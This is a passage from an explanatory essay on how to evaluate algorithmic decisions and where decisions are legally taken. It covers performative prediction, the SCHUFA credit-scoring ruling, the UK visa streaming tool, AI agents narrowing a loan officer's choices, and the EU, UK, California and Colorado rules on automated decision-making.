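The researchers got around this by using the fact that cases reached judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The outcomes of the lenient judges' 90 are all on record. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of them to jail, and the remaining 80 are compared with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 get into trouble, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did. The researchers never had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

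In one policy simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They found that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. In the main New York analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court, because that was the risk judges were required to consider under state law.

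These estimates assume that judges received comparable cases. They also assume that the lenient judges were about as good as the strict ones at using what they saw in court, since otherwise the two groups of 80 would differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The simulation behind the headline figures re-ranked every defendant, so it had to estimate outcomes for jailed people from those of released people with similar records. Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence in particular, but when the researchers checked other offences, they found reductions in every category, including violent crime. The results describe what would have happened if courts had followed the algorithm, and judges who see a risk score may not follow it.

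Researchers are still working on this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty of evaluating a new system with data collected under the decisions it is supposed to improve. He credits Eli Ben-Michael and co-authors with replacing rough rules of thumb with more rigorous estimates, which they demonstrated in a real criminal justice setting. Missing outcomes also affect tests of human reviewers, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for judging overrides despite them.

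### Does acting on the forecast change the outcome?

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a lender charges a borrower more because it predicts a default, the higher payments can cause one. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues described this problem mathematically and called it performative prediction.

Take a lender that charges 5 per cent interest plus half of the predicted probability of default. Suppose that in a group of similar borrowers, 6 in 100 would default at 5 per cent interest, and that each extra point of interest pushes one more into default. The lender's first model predicts 8 per cent, and the lender retrains it on the results:

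| Model | Predicted default | Interest rate | Actual default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Third | 11% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| After many rounds | 12% | 11% | 12% |

The lender starts with a forecast that is too low and corrects it until it matches the results exactly. Half of the defaults happen because of the interest rate that the forecast led the lender to charge, but an auditor who checked only accuracy would approve the last model.

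Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that its own use produces. The lender's 12 per cent forecast is stable in this sense, so retraining will never change it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is its average error on the data that its own use produces. A stable model can be very different from an optimal one. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the 12 per cent forecast has an average squared error of 0.106. If the lender had predicted zero and charged everyone 5 per cent, the error would have been 0.060. The zero forecast is too low, since 6 in 100 borrowers would still default, but its error is smaller because cheaper loans make repayment more common and so easier to predict.

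*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a general result of this kind: a predictor can be calibrated to the outcomes it helps to produce and still have the highest possible performative risk. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that using a forecast was a good idea. The lender should not necessarily charge everyone 5 per cent, though, because it would also earn less on each loan, and smaller prediction errors don't necessarily mean higher profits or better-off borrowers.

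If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to do badly, those patients may do badly for lack of treatment, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that this can happen, and concludes that hospitals should look first at changes in treatment and patients' outcomes, then at predictive performance. The paper analyzes a deliberately simple setting, so it doesn't establish how often this happens with real models. Conversely, when doctors treat a high-risk patient early and she recovers, a useful warning looks like a false alarm.

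Some critics think the mathematics encourages the wrong response. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that researchers treat performativity as a technical problem to solve, when it is a basic condition of all applied machine learning. That seems too strong, since a rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. The paper recommends continuous engagement by institutions instead of a search for equilibrium. The lender example partly supports its criticism, because retraining leads straight to an equilibrium that is bad for borrowers.

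*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention, which suggests a way to test whether its predictions affect outcomes. A lender could charge a random subset of borrowers the same rate regardless of their scores, then compare their defaults with those of borrowers who had the same scores but paid the rate those scores implied.

### The case against deciding from individual predictions

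*Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, argues that these problems are too common and too hard to fix for organisations to treat them as occasional defects. The paper uses "predictive optimization" for systems in which an organisation makes decisions about individuals by predicting a future outcome, using a rule that machine learning has produced from data. The term covers the bank's default model but not a model that looks for a tumour in a scan, because the tumour is either already there or not.

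They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and identified seven recurring flaws. Three correspond closely to the questions above: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the target may not match what anyone cares about, and the training data may not resemble the people the organisation applies the model to. The other four are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that performance differs between groups, that people have few ways to contest a decision, and that people may change their behaviour to get a better score.

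Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws cancel out the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that vendors claim for these systems. They would treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids those flaws. In their 2022 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract of the published version they argue that it fails "on its own terms". The later claim is easier to test because the systems can be checked against what their vendors promise.

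The seven flaws aren't equally serious. The health-cost case suggests that a developer can largely repair a bad target once someone notices it, and a bank can run a trial to learn what payment holidays achieve. Limits on predictability are harder to overcome. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* gives reasons to expect that forecasts of how people's lives will go may remain inaccurate whoever makes them, even with more data. Scores are also hard to contest. The loan applicant can correct a wrong income figure, but she has no obvious way to argue with the fact that people with similar records have often defaulted.

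### Compared with whom?

Defenders of algorithms reply that somebody has to decide anyway. A judge who sets bail is also predicting, from fewer cases and with less feedback than an algorithm, and a loan officer never learns what happened to the people she refused. On this view, an algorithm's flaws count against it only if the person it would replace does better. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021), which draws lessons from the use of algorithms in criminal justice, names both sides of this comparison in its title.

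The bail study is the best-known evidence for this reply, and later work also supports it. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They divided each policy's benefits by its net cost to the government, a ratio that is infinite if the policy pays for itself, and found that every policy did. They call this a "free lunch", but they recommend more development and careful evaluation, not necessarily wider use. Their results concern particular algorithms, so they don't show that the product a court or bank buys will do as well.

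A flawed system can still be an improvement, but this defence is weaker when the comparison uses the wrong target or leaves out people whose outcomes nobody saw. If the hospital had compared doctors and the algorithm by how well they forecast costs, the algorithm could have done much better and still overlooked the sicker patients.

Besides using a prediction or leaving the decision to an unaided person, an organisation can try to change the outcome. If defendants miss court because they forget the date, a court could send reminders before it jails anyone because of a prediction. A lender could offer a lower rate and prevent some of the defaults it was trying to forecast. Better predictions of who will miss court or default don't help an organisation notice these options, and may distract it from them.

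Some of the disagreement has since narrowed. All four critics co-wrote a working paper (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) which notes that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems, and argues for studying them as interventions. Defenders such as Ludwig and colleagues also want careful evaluation. A bank that took this advice would compare what happens to applicants when its officers decide, when the model decides and when the two decide together. It would also need to lend to some people who would be refused under all three arrangements, because otherwise it would have no repayment records for them.

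## Finding the step at which a decision is taken

A bank has to know whether its officers or its model determines the outcome before it can compare them. The signature on a refusal letter shows who is responsible for the decision, but the step that settled it may have happened much earlier, sometimes in a different company.

### Tracing a process from data to outcome

An organisation can find the step at which it takes a decision about a person by listing everything that happens from the first piece of data about them until the outcome takes effect, including anything a supplier does. For each step, it can record which outcomes were open to the person before and after it. It can then check whether anyone later in the process can restore an outcome that the step removed, and whether anyone ever does. If nobody can, the organisation has committed itself at that step, which makes the step a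 decision about the person even if the term in the software's manual is "sorting" or "prioritisation".

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company. Software scores every application and rejects the 800 with the lowest scores. A recruiter reviews the other 200 and departs from the software's ranking in 40 cases.

| Step | The 800 | The 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Software scores all applications | Every outcome still open | Every outcome still open |
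| Software keeps the top 200 | Rejection, and nobody opens the file | Every outcome still open |
| Recruiter reviews the ranking | No effect | Interview or rejection |

The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the person departs from the system's output. Here it is 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent. The recruiter departed from the software for only 4 per cent of all applicants, and for none of the 800 she did not review, so the override rate can make her seem more independent than she was.

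The company could even raise her override rate while reducing her influence. If it sent her only 50 applications and she departed from the ranking in 15, her override rate would rise to 30 per cent, but she would be changing the software's result for only 1.5 per cent of applicants. The software would reject the other 950 on its own.

The score and the cut-off at 200 together decided the 800 rejections, because the recruiter never saw those applications. The company might reply that no recruiter has time to read 1,000 applications, and that a human sifter would have rejected most of them after a glance. That may be a good reason to automate the first sift, but it doesn't give the recruiter a part in those rejections.

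Other steps make an outcome less likely without ruling it out. If the recruiter works down the ranking and is tired by the 150th file, a low rank hurts an applicant even though no outcome has been ruled out for her. How strongly a step must influence the result to count as a decision is partly a legal question, and it has reached the EU's highest court.

### The SCHUFA case

The leading authority is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) commonly called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group did.

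A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If that is the probability that she would repay, her chance of default was about 14 per cent, close to the 12 per cent of the loan applicant in the earlier example. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret as business information. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

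The applicant, the agency and the lender thus all had a part in the refusal, but the lender took no part in the litigation. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, and SCHUFA joined the case. The court then asked the CJEU whether producing such a score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

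The CJEU answered yes in December 2023. Article 22 has three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble extends it to "a measure", and the judges thought this broad enough to include calculating a credit score. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automatic. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse loans to consumers with poor scores in almost all cases. They concluded that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" of this kind.

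The judges supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in legal protection when the process is split between two companies. People can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no such right against SCHUFA. She might have it against the lender, but the lender generally couldn't provide the information because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

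This is a good reason to make SCHUFA answerable for its scores, but it doesn't show that SCHUFA decides in the ordinary sense. SCHUFA doesn't lend, and a bank with a lower cut-off could have accepted OQ on the same score. The Court established that a company can't avoid the law on automated decisions by leaving the refusal to its customers, if they nearly always refuse people with low scores.

Noguera (2024) reports in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies had commonly assumed they could stay outside Article 22 by having a person take the last step. The ruling also weakened that defence, because the Court's reasoning about the score doesn't depend on whether a bank employee looked at OQ's file. An agency in SCHUFA's position now needs one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring and protects their rights.

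### One score, many buyers

Genicot welcomed the result but saw a problem. If one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another treats the score as one of several factors, the same score is a decision when the first bank buys it but only information when the second does. The agency has to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, when it may not know who will buy the score. Buyers may also include landlords, employers and insurers. He suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions, and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses the score.

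Agencies may know more about their buyers than this criticism implies. A judgment of the LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, describes an agency that adjusts its basic score according to the buyer's industry and the type of transaction. An agency that knows it is scoring a mobile phone contract for a telecoms company could also ask whether that company rejects people automatically, though it would have to trust the answer.

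Courts have mostly kept the test conditional, which makes it harder for claimants to succeed. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), appeal judges at the OLG Nürnberg wrote that the mere possibility that a score influenced a contract isn't enough. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the OLG München similarly required claimants to identify a decision that rested decisively on the score. In an earlier notice, *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), the OLG München wrote that a score nobody outside the agency has seen has no significant effect on anyone. All three are advance notices of how the judges expected to rule, not final judgments.

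The test can also favour the claimant. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 ruling in which a Bamberg court found that the score did play the determining role. But the evidence is usually in the lender's files, and a refused applicant rarely knows how much weight the lender gave to her score. If she has to prove that weight before the agency owes her an explanation, part of the gap in legal protection that concerned the CJEU returns.

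Within two weeks of the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2023), applied it outside credit. The case concerned an algorithm that the public employment service used to sort job seekers into categories, while internal guidelines left the final decision to its counsellors. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, connect this case to SCHUFA. An English summary, IOE's *Austria*, reports that the tool qualified outright as automated decision-making, but the court's own test is more conditional. Under that test, profiling is a decision if its result decisively guides what someone else does next and so significantly affects the person profiled.

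The same organisation ran the Austrian tool and employed the counsellors, so there was no split like that between an agency and a lender. On that reasoning, a company that builds its own screening software is in the same position as one that buys scores from outside. The VwGH (2026) restated the test in a case where the appellant sarcastically asked whether it was enough to have possibly contributed "somehow, somewhere, sometime" to an automated decision.

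Legislators have been slower to settle which step counts as the decision. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that section 31 of Germany's data protection act could authorise SCHUFA's work, because the section regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them. In lecture slides, Blasek (2025) still described the section as contrary to EU law. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules so that a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision". That wording does not specify which step is the decision.

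### Processes with several stages

Two British researchers had described most of these difficulties before the CJEU ruled. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined processes that combine several automated and manual stages, and identified five complications in applying Article 22 to them. All five arise in the recruitment example:

| Complication | At the recruiting company |
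|---|---|
| A process with adequate human input overall can still be fully automated for some people | The recruiter works carefully, but never on the 800 |
| It is unclear where the decision is | It could be the score, the cut-off at 200 or the recruiter's shortlist |
| "Significant effect" could mean a possible effect or one that actually occurs | The same score rejects one applicant and merely ranks another |
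| An early automated stage can rule out later outcomes despite human input | The recruiter can't interview someone whose file she never receives |
| Attention to the last step distracts from the earlier ones | An auditor interviews the recruiter and never asks who chose 200 |

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could turn this into clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic systems. The German rulings so far support that doubt. Tracing each group of applicants separately deals with the first complication, and largely with the fourth, without any new legal theory. The third is harder, because the company has to decide which safeguards to build before it knows whom the score will reject.

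In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt calls the fifth complication perhaps the most significant. She gives the example of software that infers how much a customer is willing to pay. Staff who decide on insurance, housing or credit may use that figure without seeing how it limits their options.

The UK's visa "streaming tool" shows how much an early stage can influence a decision without ruling out any outcome. From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office used it to rate visa applications green, amber or red by risk. The rating was based on a series of yes-or-no questions, and nationality was one of the factors. An officer then granted or refused the visa. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (ICIBI, 2017), a report by government inspectors on two visa processing centres, contains figures for visit visas in Croydon in January and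 February 2017. The last column below is based on a working day of seven and a half hours.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Daily target per officer | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 25 | 18 minutes |

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory. According to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), the Home Office replied that it "only used [it] to allocate applications, not to decide them". The department stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

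The figures partly support the Home Office. Officers granted almost half of the red applications, so a red rating is very different from a poor score that almost always leads to refusal. Among applications to settle in the UK, they granted a larger share of the reds (72.22 per cent) than of the ambers (62.5 per cent). A red rating therefore doesn't seem to amount to a refusal under the "draws strongly" test.

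But the rating determined how closely an officer examined an application. Amber and red applications went through extra checks, such as calls to employers, which turn up more reasons to refuse. Two similar applicants could therefore get different results because a yes-or-no question about their countries gave one of them a higher risk rating. The percentages can't separate this effect from real differences in risk, since nobody gave green applications the same checks as red ones for comparison.

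Apart from general quality checks, managers also had no duty to review a decision that matched the rating, so an officer who agreed with the tool was less likely to have the decision reviewed. The inspectors warned of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that fits the rating. When the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions, although the same managers had called it only an indicator.

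Tracing would identify the officer's choice as the decision and the rating as a step that made some outcomes more likely. Someone who asks only who decided would then conclude that the tool was not at fault, so Palmiotto wants the analysis of such systems to start from the rights they affect rather than from whether the decision was automated. According to the ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, the Home Office later adopted a system for visit visas called the "interim workflow routing solution", a name that also implies the software is not part of the decision.

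### When a person has fixed the rule

The legislation does not define "decision", but the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes a definition in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) dated 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A credit score seems to fit this definition whoever buys it, since it is a conclusion that may influence a lender. That would remove one of Genicot's difficulties, although the restrictions still apply only if the effect is significant and nobody has meaningful involvement.

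As an exception, the ICO does not count a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. If a shop decides which payment cards it accepts and its till rejects the others, the shop made the decision. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision when it analyses someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and blocks the lease, because it has assessed the person.

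This exception may not cover the bank's 10 per cent threshold. A risk committee fixed the threshold, and the software only checks whether 12 is more than 10, a comparison as simple as the till's. But the 12 per cent comes from an analysis of the woman's income, debts and repayment history, just as the platform's verdict comes from an analysis of the tenant. If the score and the threshold count as one system, the exception can't apply to the bank. The bank could claim that a person had already made the decision only by treating the two as separate steps.

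Some rules are harder to place:

| Rule that a person has fixed | Does the system evaluate anyone? |
|---|---|
| Reject cards the shop doesn't accept | No, the rule is about the card |
| Refuse applicants who earn less than €20,000 | Arguably not, because it checks one fact |
| Give points for income, savings and missed payments, and refuse anyone below 50 | Probably, although staff wrote every line of the scoring sheet |
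| Refuse anyone whose modelled risk is above 10 per cent | Yes |

Someone who earns €19,500 and has large savings may be a safe borrower, yet the second rule rejects her without anyone reading her file. The ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as having a significant effect. One defence of its exception is that a person chose the limit, and the applicant can easily learn the reason for her refusal and argue that the limit is unfair, which is more than most people can do with a model's score. But the person who chose the limit was setting a general policy and did not consider her case.

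The exception also seems to conflict with another part of the draft, where the ICO says that designing or building an automated system doesn't count as meaningful human involvement because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Setting an income limit happens just as early. The two passages are compatible if the exception covers only rules like the shop's, which require no assessment of a person. The income limit would then fall outside the exception, but the ICO doesn't make clear in the draft whether the exception is that narrow.

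A generous reading would exempt a great deal. Each yes-or-no question in the visa tool was a simple rule, but together they produced a risk rating for the applicant. Hildebrandt raises a related worry that AI laws may leave gaps if they cover only systems that learn from data and omit decision support that follows fixed rules.

The draft is clearer on timing. A person has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because some cases will go unchecked. If the recruiting company had someone read 20 of the 800 rejected applications, the other 780 rejections would still be solely automated.

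### Assistants and software agents

A score is easy to mark on a diagram because it arrives at one point. AI assistants are harder to trace because they may give a person a summary, a list of options or a finished letter, each the product of many small choices. Software agents are harder still because they carry out a task in several steps and choose each next step themselves.

Even a search tool can shape a decision in this way. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, discuss an application that finds earlier cases similar to the one a welfare official has to decide. The official decides whether to grant the benefit, but the software selects which precedents she reads. Writing before the SCHUFA judgment, they argued that "decision" should include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result. They conceded that this reading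 leaves the word "solely" in Article 22 with little effect. The CJEU's test offers a middle course, under which it would matter whether officials almost always follow the cases the tool shows them.

benjosaur, in *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by someone who builds AI tools for government, gives a case further from any individual decision. When thousands of people respond to a public consultation, officials can have a language model label the themes. Ministers still decide on the policy, but a theme that the model missed or merged with another may never reach them. In benjosaur's argument, the earlier decisions set the scope of the final one, so it isn't enough to ask whether a person took the last step.

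Suppose the loan officer gives an agent the file of the self-employed woman who has income from two countries and wants to borrow €10,000. The agent works for an hour and returns a page for the officer to approve.

| What the agent did | What it closed off | Can the officer still restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Used two years of accounts and left out the third, her best | A loan based on all three years | Only if she learns that the third year exists |
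| Left out the foreign income because it couldn't verify it | A loan based on her full income | Yes, if the page mentions the omission |
| Emailed the applicant for a tax form and stopped waiting after two days | Evidence that she would have sent on the third day | Yes, by reopening the request |
| Offered two options, a refusal or a loan of €4,000 | €10,000 with a guarantor | Yes, if it occurs to her |

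When the officer approves €4,000, she makes the choice between €4,000 and nothing. But the agent ruled out the larger loan, unless she knew enough to reconsider it. Her approval also came too late to change anything that had already taken effect. If the agent could close applications with missing documents, it could turn people away before any officer saw their files, leaving them in the same position as the 800 job applicants.

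Using an agent may not by itself make the officer's decision automated, because human assistants narrow choices too. When a junior colleague writes a two-option memo, most people would still say that her manager made the decision. But the manager can ask the colleague what she left out and why. The officer can find this out only if the system records the sources the agent opened and the options it dropped, and if she has time to read the record. The agent's own account of its reasons may not help much, because language models' stated error costs poorly matched their choices in the tests by Yamin and colleagues.

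Marking every step would also be pointless, because an agent may take dozens on a single file and most only fetch or copy something. benjosaur separates mechanical steps, such as pasting a report into an email, from steps that involve a value judgment, such as deciding what belongs in a summary. For the loan, the steps to mark are those where another reasonable choice would have changed what the officer could approve.

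The bank can look for them by running the same file through the agent several times and comparing the options it offers. One different result would prove little, because two careful officers might also disagree, so benjosaur suggests comparing the spread of outcomes with and without the AI. But if the €10,000 loan appears on the page in only half of the runs, whether the officer considers it depends largely on which run she happens to get.

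## Testing a system against the legal definitions

A recruiter reads a software ranking of CVs before she chooses whom to interview. Reading the ranking may take the process outside the rules on automated decisions in the EU, the UK and California, but it helps to bring the process under the rules in Colorado.

The laws in the table give different results because they use different tests. The first three depend on whether a person is meaningfully involved, the next three on what the software's output contributes to the decision, and the last on whether a doctor can check the basis of a recommendation.

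| Law | What brings a system under it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | In force; the European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
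| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | Applies from 1 January 2027, but a court order restricts enforcement |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | A listed high-risk use, unless the system poses no significant risk of harm | Duties postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system that assists or replaces a federal official's judgment | In force |
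| US exemption for clinical decision support | Clinical software whose basis the doctor can't independently review | In force; new guidance in January 2026 |

### Is a person meaningfully involved?

An organisation may take a decision that meets the conditions of Article 22 only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

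It is hard to say when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. A bank that refuses online loan applications automatically can argue that its customers expect an answer in seconds. But if a rival's officers take the same decisions by hand, automation looks convenient rather than necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have taken it, which would settle the question in the bank's favour. The proposal would also change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to such decisions into a list of conditions for taking them. The European Parliament and the Council must agree before it becomes law. The proposal would not change the basic test, so a bank with a real reviewer would stay outside Article 22 either way.

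In the UK, organisations can now take most significant decisions by software alone without having to qualify for an exception. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The older restrictions still apply mainly to decisions based on sensitive data. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was based on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

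The UK's change reduces the legal consequences of admitting that a decision is automated. A British lender that removes its loan officers has to add a way to challenge refusals, whereas a German lender that does the same may have no lawful ground for the refusals. The German lender therefore has more to gain from keeping a person in the process, even if that person does nothing useful.

Under California's regulations, software counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires someone who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this a relatively high bar. The rules also leave out many small companies, because they apply to a business only if it has annual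 revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision, such as whether to provide a loan, a home, a job or health care, must tell people beforehand. It must explain on request how the software produced its output and how the business used that output. It must also let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Software that only assesses whether applicants can do a job is exempt from the opt-out if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that in practice an opt-out requires a second process that doesn't use the software.

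A Californian company therefore isn't using ADMT, and doesn't have to give any of these notices, if a qualified reviewer analyses each case before the decision. If the reviewer only hears appeals afterwards, the company doesn't have to offer an opt-out but must still give the notices.

### Did the output influence the decision?

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions in 2024, but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It applies only when the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

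An output has material influence if it is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and it affects the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying.

Suppose a loan officer sees a default score of 12 per cent but refuses the applicant because she is 17 and the bank lends only to adults. The score had no effect on the outcome. If the applicant is 30 and the officer refuses her because of the score and a missed payment, the score passes both parts of the test, even though the officer made the decision and had another reason for it.

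The act exempts calculators, spell-checkers and simple spreadsheets, along with tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. If a language model's summary of a loan file describes the applicant as "financially unstable", it does more than summarise. It would probably lose the exemption, because rules that the state proposed in August 2026 count an opinion or characterisation as an inference. A neutral summary that omits her best year of accounts might keep the exemption, although the omission could lead the lender to refuse her the loan.

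Under the Colorado act, a company that uses a covered system must notify people in advance, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. This includes offering someone a materially worse price that limits their access to the service. The person can then have wrong data corrected, though not a score or a prediction, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The company must keep records for three years. A lender can use the notices that federal credit law already requires if they also contain the information required by the Colorado act.

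*Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), stresses that the act contains no general exception for human review. It adds that most outputs will pass the test in practice, since a company would otherwise have no reason to use the tool. This argument is good for a CV ranker but weaker for a backup tool that rarely changes anything.

### How Colorado defines a trivial factor

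The act does not define "de minimis". The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two definitions and invited comments on which to adopt. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental, and counting for less than other factors is not enough. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, and it may qualify if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

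The two standards can give different answers when a small factor tips the balance. Suppose an employer gives the interview 90 per cent of the weight and a software score 10 per cent:

| | Interview | Software score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 80 | 40 | 76.0 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 70 | 77.2 |

Candidate B gets the job, although A did better in the interview and would have been hired without the software. Under Standard 1, the score clearly isn't trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that it is de minimis because the interview counted for nine times as much as the score. The word "substantial" could refer to either a factor's weight or its effect on the outcome.

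Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, argues that companies would find it easier to place a tool outside the act under Standard 2. Trade associations had asked for a higher threshold before the August draft. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, complained that "non-de minimis" was a much lower threshold than California's. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, wanted the act to apply only where someone substantially relied on the output. One indicator it suggested was whether the outcome would plausibly have differed without the software. That indicator counts against the employer in the example above.

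Both standards came with the same presumption. The state would presume material influence if an output met three conditions:

- it concerned the person whose case was being decided;
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or the company used it to screen what she saw;
- it was consistent with the outcome.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

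A company could rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 1, it might show that the decision-maker recorded her own judgment before she saw the output, never looked at the output, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. The bank that refused the 17-year-old could cite its age limit. Under Standard 2, the company would show that someone with the necessary authority and expertise independently analysed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with it.

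In October the department published a revised draft that adopted Standard 2. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the revision added two considerations: whether a company's internal materials direct staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the software processes data that the decision-maker couldn't reasonably review or replicate. In one of the revision's examples, reported in National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a tool scores employees for promotion, and the presumption applies even though the manager interviews every candidate and reads their files.

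The department adopted final rules on 19 November 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists three situations in which an output may materially influence a decision under these rules: the decision-maker reviewed it, the company used it to filter or organise the information she considered, or the company used it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The third situation appears to fix a gap in the drafts, where the presumption applied only if a decision-maker reviewed the output or software screened what she saw. Read literally, the presumption didn't cover a refusal that no person looked at. The act would still have covered such a refusal, but the state couldn't have relied on the presumption in the clearest case.

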